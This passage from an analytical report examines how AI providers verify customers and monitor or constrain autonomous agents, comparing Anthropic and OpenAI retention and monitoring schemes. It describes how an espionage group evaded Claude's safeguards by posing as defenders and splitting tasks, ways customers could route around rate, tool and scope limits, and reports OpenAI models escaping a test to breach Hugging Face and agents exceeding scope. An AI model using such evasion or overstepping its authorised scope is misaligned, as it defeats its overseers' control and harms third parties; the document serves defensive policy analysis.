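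The results for individuals were mixed. Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn in the month before the law. The least active of them reduced their aggressive posts by 30%, but the most active increased theirs, even though swearing across the whole forum had fallen most clearly among heavy posters. One possible explanation is that some abusive people left and others arrived, so the forum became politer without its regulars changing much. Most large Korean sites had verified their members at sign-up before 2007, so existing members did not have to do anything new. The change that July was probably in users' awareness that the site could identify them, more than in the site's ability to do so.

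A later study, Cho and Kwon's *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (2015), found the opposite effect. It compared 13,219 comments from 26 news sites during the campaign for the April 2012 general election, when the law was nearing its end and 21 of the sites had stopped verifying commenters. Comments with swearing or name-calling made up 18.1% of the total on sites that still verified and 11.5% on the others. After matching commenters by how much they wrote and whether they used a social media login, Cho and Kwon estimated that verification was associated with an increase of 6.1 percentage points. They treat the sites' compliance as random, which is a strong assumption because the five sites that kept verifying may have attracted angrier readers.

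The same study compared people who logged in through a social media account, which let other readers click through to their profile, with people who did not. The social media group's comments were abusive 10.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the others, and the gap was 5.4 points after matching. People chose how to log in, so this difference too could reflect the kind of people they were. Still, it fits Nagin's point about informal costs, since a profile exposes the commenter to people she knows. That slightly weakens the case for proposals that would make an agent's owner traceable without making her name public. The Korean sites already did this, and the evidence that it worked is mixed.

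South Korea's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% under the country's real-name law, according to a TechCrunch article cited by Poynter (2012). The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012 because it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment.

People often swear at politicians on impulse and gain nothing from it, so they may not weigh the consequences at all. An offender who has spent weeks writing a scaffold to break into a company has had time to think about getting caught. That should make her easier to deter if the risk is real, but also better at avoiding detection.

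### Turning people away at the door

Verification can also reduce misuse through screening. Some people who intend harm leave at the sign-up page because they will not hand over a passport. Unlike deterrence, screening changes who the customers are rather than how they behave.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for access and 20 of them plan to misuse it. The identity check puts off 15 of the 20, along with 50 honest applicants who dislike sending a selfie to a stranger. Of the 935 who remain, 5 plan misuse, so the share of bad customers has fallen from 2% to about 0.5%, but the check has not changed the plans of those five.

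Screening has a considerable advantage for a provider that sees little of its customers' agents, because it works even if nobody would ever have noticed the harm or traced it to an account. It does not depend on the chain of probabilities in the formula, only on the check putting off bad applicants more than good ones. OpenAI's application form seems to rely on both mechanisms. OpenAI writes there that it does not expect identity checks and questions about professional use to prevent all misuse, but that they significantly reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards.

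The five who get through, however, are probably the most determined of the original 20, or the ones with access to someone else's documents. The other 15 may go elsewhere. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reported that abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites that the Korean law did not cover. Someone turned away by one AI provider can likewise try another, or download a model and run it herself, though she may have to settle for a weaker one. Screening therefore protects the public best when the provider's model is well ahead of the alternatives.

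The Korean evidence also suggests that identity checks put off some ordinary users. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet* found a clear short-term fall in the number of comments on Daum, a leading Korean portal, after the law took effect. Posts on Cho and Kim's nickname forum also fell at first, but rose well above their earlier level within six months. Security researchers may be less likely than commenters to leave over a passport check, because access to a strong model is worth more to them than arguing about politics is to commenters.

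Providers could show how much verification achieves by publishing violation rates for verified and unverified accounts. Anthropic's ban counts do not separate the two, and OpenAI gives no rates to support the statement on its application form. Published rates would still need careful interpretation. In the invented example, verified customers would have a violation rate about a quarter of the original rate purely because of which customers left. Customers with trusted access also have models that refuse less, which could push their rate up. A better test would follow the same accounts before and after a verification requirement, alongside similar accounts that did not yet face one. Providers that introduce verification in stages, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, could collect that data.

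## What a provider can see of a customer's agent

The threat of losing an account or a court case can deter a customer only if she thinks somebody might notice the harm. The victim might find traces on its own systems, and the provider might find signs in the traffic through its models. The provider can look first, because the model's request to use a tool passes through the provider's computers before the agent acts on it. But a request made for an attack often looks much like one made for ordinary work, and the provider has to judge it from the text it receives.

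### What a model call reveals

That text can reveal a lot, since it includes the instructions, tool descriptions and reported results of the run so far. On the night the invented firm's agent follows a link from the online shop to the payment company, the provider's model outputs a request to scan the payment company's address. The provider therefore has the victim's address before the first probe arrives. It does not have the clients' letters, so it cannot tell this address from the others the agent scans that night. If the engineers had copied the list of permitted addresses into the standing instruction, the provider could in principle check the address against it, but it would be relying on the firm's list.

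The provider cannot see the machine that runs the scaffold. It doesn't know which passwords the machine holds, which networks it can reach, or whether its target is a real server or an empty practice one. It also cannot see any review that happens after its answer arrives.

A customer can also divide the work among several providers. The scaffold might plan with one company's model, write code with another's and send anything that both refuse to a model on the customer's own server. Each provider would then see only part of the transcript, and that part might look harmless.

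Tools that run on third parties' servers create a similar but smaller gap. OpenAI lets its models use these tools, and warns customers that the third party's retention policy covers any data sent to it. OpenAI can see what goes to the server and what comes back, but not what the server does in between.

### A sample of a million tool calls

The best public measurement of what a provider can learn from this traffic comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (a model's structured requests to use a tool) from the company's public API. They studied each call separately because they could not reliably join calls into sessions.

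Claude read each tool call together with the standing instruction and the conversation up to that point, and scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it was operating independently. Claude also estimated how complex the task was and whether a human was involved. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. They regard the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying traffic, so they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

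About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound because it found in manual checks that Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved. A transcript may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating or analysing them, such as when sorting a shopper's complaint. The real share of calls with a person directing the agent is therefore probably below 73%.

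Transcripts can also make an agent look less supervised than it is. An engineer may approve each action after the answer has left Anthropic's computers, and that approval never appears in the transcript. The 73% is an upper limit on the supervision that Claude could correctly infer from the text, and nobody knows how much supervision took place out of view.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as autonomously finding unknown vulnerabilities or writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also take on more of the complex work. People seem to supervise agents least on tasks where a mistake or a crime could do the most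 damage.

The study was not designed to find misuse and would miss some. It left out clusters with too few calls or too few customers, so an unusual activity by one customer would not appear. Because it sampled by call, it also gave more weight to agents that make many calls, such as those that repeatedly edit files, than to agents that need only three. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls.

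### Real attacks and rehearsals

Among Anthropic's published examples, the cluster of calls with the highest risk score involved building hidden code to steal API keys, disguised as a legitimate feature. It scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security evaluations that tested how a model would behave, but it could not confirm this. It also could not tell whether agents' cryptocurrency trades were carried out.

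A realistic test is meant to look like a real attack. If a tester sets up a fake bank and asks an agent to rob it, the tool results will describe a bank. An attacker can also claim in the standing instruction that a real bank is fake.

Because of this uncertainty, a provider that treats every apparent theft as real will ban security researchers, who are among the customers it most wants to keep. If it assumes that most apparent thefts are tests, it will miss some real ones.

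### Whole sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic can see much more of what Claude Code, its own agent, does, so the February study could measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The researchers could also see how people supervised the agent. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. A provider that saw only isolated tool calls might conclude from the missing approvals that nobody was paying attention.

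In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The researchers could also list its reasons for stopping, such as to request missing credentials or access (12% of stops) or to request approval before acting (11%).

None of this is available for the invented firm's agent, whose requests might come from several runs at once. Overlapping history can suggest which requests belong to the same run, unless the scaffold has summarised or divided that history. Anthropic called for research across the industry on linking requests without invading customers' privacy. A provider could require customers to label each run, but a dishonest customer could give every request a new label.

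Claude Code is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software, so findings about it may not carry over to agents that trade or run penetration tests.

### Harm spread over several requests

A provider that reads every word of a customer's requests can still miss an attack if it reads each request separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary, but together they might suggest that a break-in is under way.

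Linking questions can make weak evidence of an attack much stronger. Suppose one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of question is twice as common in attackers' sessions as in honest ones. A single such question raises the probability of an attack only to about 1 in 5,000, too low for any provider to act on. Ten questions that each provide independent evidence of the same strength raise it to about 9%, and fifteen raise it to about 77%.

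Real questions are not independent, however. An honest penetration tester might ask all fifteen in one evening because her work requires it. By linking her requests, the provider would see that somebody was preparing an intrusion, but it would still need to find out whether she had permission.

Some kinds of misuse cannot be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of a thief who uses a company's stolen credentials. The thief's first question may be one the company's staff could have asked, so the provider has to notice a change from the account's normal behaviour. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds groups that coordinate across accounts, and agents that continue after being told to stop.

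Checking a single call late in a run covers much of that run, because the call includes history from earlier in the run. But the check cannot connect one run with another or follow work that the scaffold has split among several agents. Doing so requires a record of earlier requests, and many business customers had contracts under which the provider kept no such record.

### Anthropic's thirty days

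On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. The rule changed little for most people, because Anthropic already retained data from its consumer plans. But organisations with zero data retention had to switch retention on for any workspace that would use the new models, though they could leave their other workspaces unchanged.

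According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic stores each prompt and answer, and automated systems analyse them together for patterns, such as an attacker sending hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained data stays with that company.

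Keeping data for thirty days lets a provider connect questions asked over a week, but not a campaign that asks one question a month. Anthropic can also keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a September 2026 analysis.

Many customers objected. Banks, hospitals and law firms may be unable to leave some of their records with an outside company, even for a month. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles.

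Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Since the company accepted those risks to keep the data, it probably believed that checking single requests was not enough.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

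OpenAI offered an alternative, called Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, a week after that risk report. The company agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but said it could look for them without keeping customers' data in a form its staff could read.

A request first goes through the checks that OpenAI already runs for customers with zero data retention, which examine one interaction at a time. The prompt and the answer then go into storage, either on infrastructure that the customer controls or, in an option OpenAI was still developing at the time, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems check related interactions together for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI receives a label with the category and severity of the activity, and uses it to decide whether to act against the account. The customer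 receives the full alert, which it can check against its own records, and can send OpenAI the content if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI's software can still read data stored under the customer's control. As *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out, a program has to unlock the data to scan it, so a promise that employees cannot see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems cannot. Customers also need a way to check that the program does only what OpenAI says it does.

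In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing uses hardware that shields data from the machine's operator even during processing, and remote attestation lets a machine prove which software it is running. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a proof that covers one version of a program does not cover the next.

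False alarms may be a harder problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the early announcement gave few details about them. Suppose the invented firm uses this system and its nightly tests trigger a severe cybersecurity label. OpenAI would know the category and the severity but not whether the target was the shop or the payment company. The director could explain the tests by sending the transcript and the clients' letters, if she wanted to. OpenAI's staff would have to choose between suspending a firm that may have done nothing wrong and waiting for the firm to explain.

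### What the later documents changed

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one. The documentation describes more complicated arrangements than the August preview did. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for monitoring abuse for up to 30 days, so ordinary API customers do not have zero data retention. The logs may contain customers' prompts and answers, and customers need OpenAI's approval to opt out. The two companies' policies are therefore fairly similar for most business traffic, and the dispute was about customers with special privacy terms.

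OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw those terms for particular models and customers after written notice. It can then apply one of two forms of retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

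Anthropic, by contrast, announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September, having developed it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data.

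The headline of Willing's article overstated the change by saying that Anthropic had dropped the retention requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models concerned, still gave 30 days as the default in November 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were added to it that month. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications until the new safeguards are ready for them. Anthropic can withdraw this option, including in response to misuse, and its real-time filters still apply to these customers' traffic.

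| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers stay | What the provider learns from monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | Flags, and the content behind them if a reviewer opens it |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Flags go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff need not review them |
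| OpenAI's default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Whatever its systems find in the logs |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | Nowhere after processing | The results of checks on single interactions |
| The same, with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The category and severity of suspected misuse |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Automated findings, without human review unless the law requires it |
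| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | The flagged content, which staff may read |

In September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed the criteria its systems use to decide that something is unsafe. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether scanning customer-held data catches as much as Anthropic's original rule did.

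Attacks that use several unrelated accounts may be the hardest to catch. A provider can compare customers with each other when all the data is in one place. If each customer's data stays in its own storage, the provider's systems have to move at least a summary from one store to another to detect that two accounts are working together. The companies may have solved this, but they don't explain how in their announcements.

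### Where the alerts go

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if the customer is a bank. Its security staff want to know if an employee is misusing an agent or a thief has a copied key, and they can open the records and investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer also has to staff the queue of alerts. In return, an expert who knows the business interprets each alert, probably better than an outsider could.

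In a firm of a dozen people, the person who reads the alerts may be the director. An honest director who notices an alert could learn from it that the agent has strayed, but a dishonest one could learn that the provider's systems have detected something and that she should be more careful. Alerts sent to the customer protect it from thieves and its own staff, but they deter the customer itself only if the provider also receives a signal.

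Under its version, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and can close the account, which fits the deterrence argument slightly better. Anthropic has written that its usage policy and enforcement systems still apply under the temporary zero-retention option, so it can still act too. It has been less clear about what its staff would learn from an alert once the permanent system is in place.

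Both systems depend on the stored record being complete. A customer who controls the storage might be able to delete or alter the record, unless the design prevents that. OpenAI sets additional technical and operational requirements for customers who hold their own data, and these requirements may cover tampering.

OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which shifts some of the supervisory work to them. Zero data retention does not cover several interfaces that store an agent's state, including those for agents and saved conversations. A customer who wants OpenAI to retain nothing therefore has to keep the agent's history in her own scaffold, which OpenAI cannot inspect.

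### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Providers catch serious misuse despite these gaps. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped an espionage campaign that used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group behind it breached a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, and that people had made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

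Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and a real firm's calls would contain much the same claim. They had also divided the work into pieces that looked innocent one at a time.

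The case shows that a provider can notice an attack in its own traffic without waiting for a victim to complain, but not how often this happens. Nobody can count the campaigns that providers missed, and this one was unusually conspicuous, with thousands of requests, often several per second. The group also used Claude Code, the product in which Anthropic can follow whole sessions. An equally skilled group that wrote its own scaffold and worked slowly would have been harder to spot. Some outside security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

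Noticing the campaign did not prevent all the harm, because some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Late detection matters less for deterrence, since an offender can still fear a later ban or investigation. But a government-backed group has little to fear from a closed account.

The more recent evidence is less specific. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that in the previous few months it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved agents that took destructive action autonomously. It gave no number of cases, and it was explaining why customers should accept monitoring. It also wrote that some of the cases involved stolen enterprise credentials, which would have made the verified customer look like the culprit.

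A provider can also miss an attack by models it trained and is running itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Indian Express. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

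## Which limits on autonomous use a provider can enforce

The provider in the invented example might want the firm's agent to run for at most four hours, ask a person before every scan and touch only the addresses in the clients' letters. These limits are easy to write into a contract, but to enforce them the provider has to find out when the agent breaks them, and it sees only what passes through its own computers. Its software can enforce some limits before the model answers, and the provider can check others afterwards from records. For the rest, it has to rely on what the customer tells it.

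The table applies this to eight limits that a provider might set on an agent running in the customer's own scaffold.

| Limit | What the provider would have to observe | How it can enforce the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model tier | The account, the project and the model named in the call | By software |
| Spending and rate | The number and size of the account's calls | By software, for its own models |
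| Forbidden content | The text of prompts and answers | By software where filters recognise it; otherwise afterwards, if it keeps the text |
| Declared tools | The list of tools in each call | By software for the list; on the customer's word for what each tool does |
| Human approval of actions | A decision that someone makes on the customer's side | On the customer's word |
| Length of unattended runs | Which calls belong to one run, and whether anyone is watching | Roughly, by capping an account's hours or calls |
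| Systems the agent may touch | The traffic that leaves the customer's server | Partly afterwards, from addresses in the transcript; otherwise on the customer's word |
| Use inside another agent | Whether a person, a program or another agent started the request | On the customer's word |

Providers already cap spending and rate. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers, the number of requests a customer may send in a given time depends on its usage tier. But a cap on model calls only loosely limits what the agent does, because the scaffold can act many times on each answer. If the provider allowed the firm ten calls a minute from eleven at night until eight in the morning, the agent could make 5,400 calls, and if the scaffold fetched a page five hundred times for each answer, the clients' servers would receive 2.7 million requests. A rate cap would have slowed the fast-moving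 espionage group that Anthropic caught, but would hardly affect a patient attacker.

A provider could also refuse any call that lists a tool for running commands. The customer could get around this by declaring no tools, because a model can write a program in its ordinary answer and the scaffold can run it.

Human approval is harder still to enforce, because a customer can write a scaffold that automatically approves every request. In principle, a provider could require physical proof that someone is present, such as a touch on a security key, before the model helps with anything risky. That would stop the firm's agent overnight until someone was there to touch the key. It would not show that the person had read the request, and someone who has to touch a key forty times in an evening will probably stop reading.

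Limiting the length of a run seems worthwhile, judging by OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack. OpenAI normally stops the agent after 300 turns, and under that limit its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. With 600 turns the gap narrowed, which suggests that the specialised model made better use of the extra time. OpenAI could enforce the cutoff because it ran the test itself. A customer's scaffold could get around such a limit by summarising its progress at turn 300 and starting what looks like a new run.

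### What OpenAI asks of agents

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, part of its developer documentation, tells cybersecurity customers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before carrying it out. They should refuse unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or risky ones for a person to approve, restrict which files and networks the agent can reach, and keep logs. They should also "fail closed when review is unavailable", meaning the agent stops if nobody can check it.

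The firm in the example would avoid most of its problems by following these instructions. But all of the steps take place in the customer's scaffold, after the model's answer has left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI has to trust the customer to carry them out. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that trusted access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope".

In its onboarding guide, OpenAI similarly asks organisations to "keep humans in the loop for high-impact findings and remediation", and to name one person to run the first workflow and another to review it. OpenAI can check that the customer has named a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer does the review.

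OpenAI can sometimes check afterwards whether the customer stayed within its authorised scope. It requires approved customers to accept its Cyber Abuse Policy, which prohibits attacks made without authorisation or "in excess of granted authorization". An investigator with the transcript could see that the agent had asked to scan the payment company, but would need the clients' letters to establish that nobody had allowed it. OpenAI normally keeps its logs for no more than 30 days. After that, the investigator would probably depend on the customer's own logs, unless OpenAI had a reason to keep its copy for longer.

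OpenAI's software enforces one rule about conduct. Automated systems monitor traffic to its cyber models for suspicious activity, and OpenAI can temporarily cut off access to the model if the signals pass a threshold. For customers with zero data retention, it also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they will occasionally flag legitimate work.

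If a customer attaches a separate label to each user's requests, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without labels, the whole organisation may lose access. A customer with many users therefore has a practical reason to label them, though OpenAI has to trust that the labels correspond to real people.

### Visibility as the price of access

The discussion so far has assumed that the customer chooses the set-up, which limits what the provider can see. But a provider can require customers who want its most permissive model to use it in a set-up that the provider can observe and partly control. This is the best answer to the objection that providers see too little to enforce anything. The objection holds for ordinary customers, but the provider can set terms that let it see more of what risky ones do.

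According to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*, OpenAI warned in April 2026 that it might put extra limits on permissive cyber models where it had less insight into a customer's intent, particularly under zero data retention and on some third-party platforms. OpenAI also made "Preserving visibility and control in deployment" one of the five pillars of its cybersecurity action plan.

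Anthropic applies a similar condition even when customers use its models through another company's software. Cursor's coding tool offers models from several providers and normally has a Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, requests to the Anthropic models with loosened cyber restrictions run with Privacy Mode off, and Cursor can't honour zero data retention for them. Other models in the same conversation keep their usual privacy settings. A programmer could therefore get an exploit from Claude and have another company's model adapt it, and Anthropic would not see the adaptation unless the conversation later returned to Claude.

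Verification makes these conditions harder to escape, because a customer who dislikes the monitoring can't easily apply again under another name. Knowing her name therefore helps the provider even if nobody ever traces an attack or takes her to court, and even if fear of those consequences doesn't deter her.

The provider's bargaining power depends on offering something the customer can't get elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. If the limits became burdensome enough, honest researchers might switch to those models too, and no provider would see what their agents do.

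The approach also reaches few customers. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals. A company whose agent sends invoices or answers complaints has no reason to apply for trusted access, so the provider can't make that access depend on conditions. The provider could attach similar conditions to models that don't require approval, but many customers objected when Anthropic did so with its 30-day retention rule.

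### The conditions on GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model finds exploitable vulnerabilities and helps to fix them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Outsiders have verified little of this. Still, a provider has more reason to insist on a narrow set-up for this model than for almost any other, so the conditions on its use are a good guide to what the provider thinks it can demand.

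| Condition | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for this model, on top of Daybreak Red | Which organisations can use the model | What their agents do with it |
| Single sign-on, so that staff log in through the employer's own system | Which people can log in | Programs that call the model with an API key |
| A project other than the organisation's default one | Which API keys work | Which software uses the key |
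| A switch that is off until an owner turns it on | Accidental use, and changes by junior staff | Everything after the owner turns it on |
| An IP allowlist, by default | Which network addresses can send calls | Which systems the agent contacts |
| Private Safety Processing, generally, for projects with zero data retention | Misuse that shows only across several requests | Acts that leave no sign in the model calls |

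A project is a division of a customer's API account with its own keys and settings. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on the default project, and only an owner of the whole organisation, not just of the project, can enable it on another one. This separates the cyber work from the customer's other traffic, so a strange request should be easier to notice, and a key leaked from a project without Daybreak won't give access to the cyber model.

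The switch ensures that somebody once decided to use the loosened model, but not that anyone is supervising it. Suppose that OpenAI has approved the invented firm to test its own website, which also sends buyers to the payment company. (OpenAI's internal-use rule prohibits testing for clients.) An owner turned the switch on in the spring, an engineer put the right key and setting into the nightly program, and the server's address is on the allowlist. When the program runs at eleven o'clock, it meets every condition even if nobody is awake. The firm could do much the same with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, because OpenAI provides an option that turns Daybreak on for a headless run, meaning one with no person at the screen.

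The IP allowlist lists the addresses from which OpenAI will accept calls, not the sites an agent may contact. A thief who copies the firm's key to his own computer can't use it there, which prevents one of the simplest ways to misuse a verified account. But when the agent follows the link to the payment company, the traffic goes straight from the firm's server to the victim, so OpenAI's allowlist can't block it. The firm would need an outbound list on its own network to do that. The inbound list may also admit more programs than intended, since many offices send all their traffic through one address. If that address is on the list, any program in the office that has the key could call the model.

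OpenAI has some protections that the customer cannot remove. According to IBTimes Australia, it added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI officials told CyberScoop the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These measures could catch the scan of the payment company. But they need some record of what the user is authorised to do, and for a nightly run that record most likely comes from the customer's own instructions.

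The training has a similar limitation, because it helps only if the scope is honest. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay "within the scope that researchers set". IBTimes Australia reported that, when OpenAI tested both models without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in only 0.07%. If those rates held for an agent that ran once a night, the older model would stray about 20 times a year and the newer one about once in four years. These are OpenAI's own results, and a real network may offer opportunities to stray that a test does not. Even a model that never left its scope would attack the payment company if a dishonest director listed it as a permitted target.

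### Agents on the provider's side

A provider can avoid many of these difficulties by writing the scaffold itself. Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, has an auto-review mode that examines actions needing elevated permissions before they happen and can block those with a significant risk of destructive behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI used the app's default settings and interface to "strongly" encourage Daybreak customers to switch to this mode from full-access mode. Customers could still decline, and organisations could customise the review policy.

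OpenAI could presumably have made auto-review compulsory inside Codex, just as it required security keys for individual members, but it left the choice to customers. It may have had good reasons, since security researchers often work on isolated practice machines, where stopping an attack protects nobody. But the example shows that even a provider with its own scaffold may not use all the control it has.

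Claude Code usually runs on a developer's own machine, but Anthropic can follow its sessions. Since 11 August 2026, organisations have also been able to list their developers' local sessions and download full transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, according to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The transcripts include the commands the agent ran, the files it read or changed and its calls to outside tools. The service stores transcripts for six years by default and does not mask passwords or personal data in them.

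The service does not cover every session, though. Hyrax reports that it returns nothing for sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, for organisations with settings for US health-privacy law, or for sessions under zero data retention. Customers who manage their own encryption keys get a list of sessions with empty transcripts, which a hurried reviewer might mistake for a complete record. Organisations with the most sensitive data are therefore likely to be among those with the fewest records to review.

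The transcripts also do not show whether the agent had permission to do what it did. A log can record that Claude Code changed a production database, but not whether the developer's employer had agreed to the change or whether the developer should have had the database password. Hyrax has a reason to stress this gap because it sells a code-review product meant to fill it, but any log of this kind has the same gap. An employer who reads the transcripts knows what it allowed its staff to do, so the logs probably help customers supervise their developers more than they help Anthropic supervise its customers.

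A provider's limits can fail even when it writes the scaffold itself. Hyrax counted six security bugs that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code in August. One of them let a session get around part of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

A provider can also steer customers towards its own agent. In 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions with other developers' scaffolds, which leaves subscribers with products such as Claude Code, where Anthropic can see their sessions. The rule makes commercial sense even without an oversight motive, because a subscription costs a flat fee and a scaffold that runs overnight can use far more computing than a person at a keyboard. Customers who pay for each call through the API can still write any scaffold, and the API would be the more obvious place for restrictions if Anthropic regarded unfamiliar scaffolds as the danger.

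The provider has the most control when it runs the agent's tools as well as the model. Suppose the director had to register the addresses she may test and prove that she controls them, and the provider's software checked each tool call against the register. If the tools ran on the firm's server, a dishonest director could get around the check with a few lines of code. The model would request a scan of "site one", a registered name, and the scaffold would send the scan to the payment company. If the tools ran on the provider's machines, the provider would need the real address to run the scan, and could refuse to connect to an unregistered one instead of relying on the director's word.

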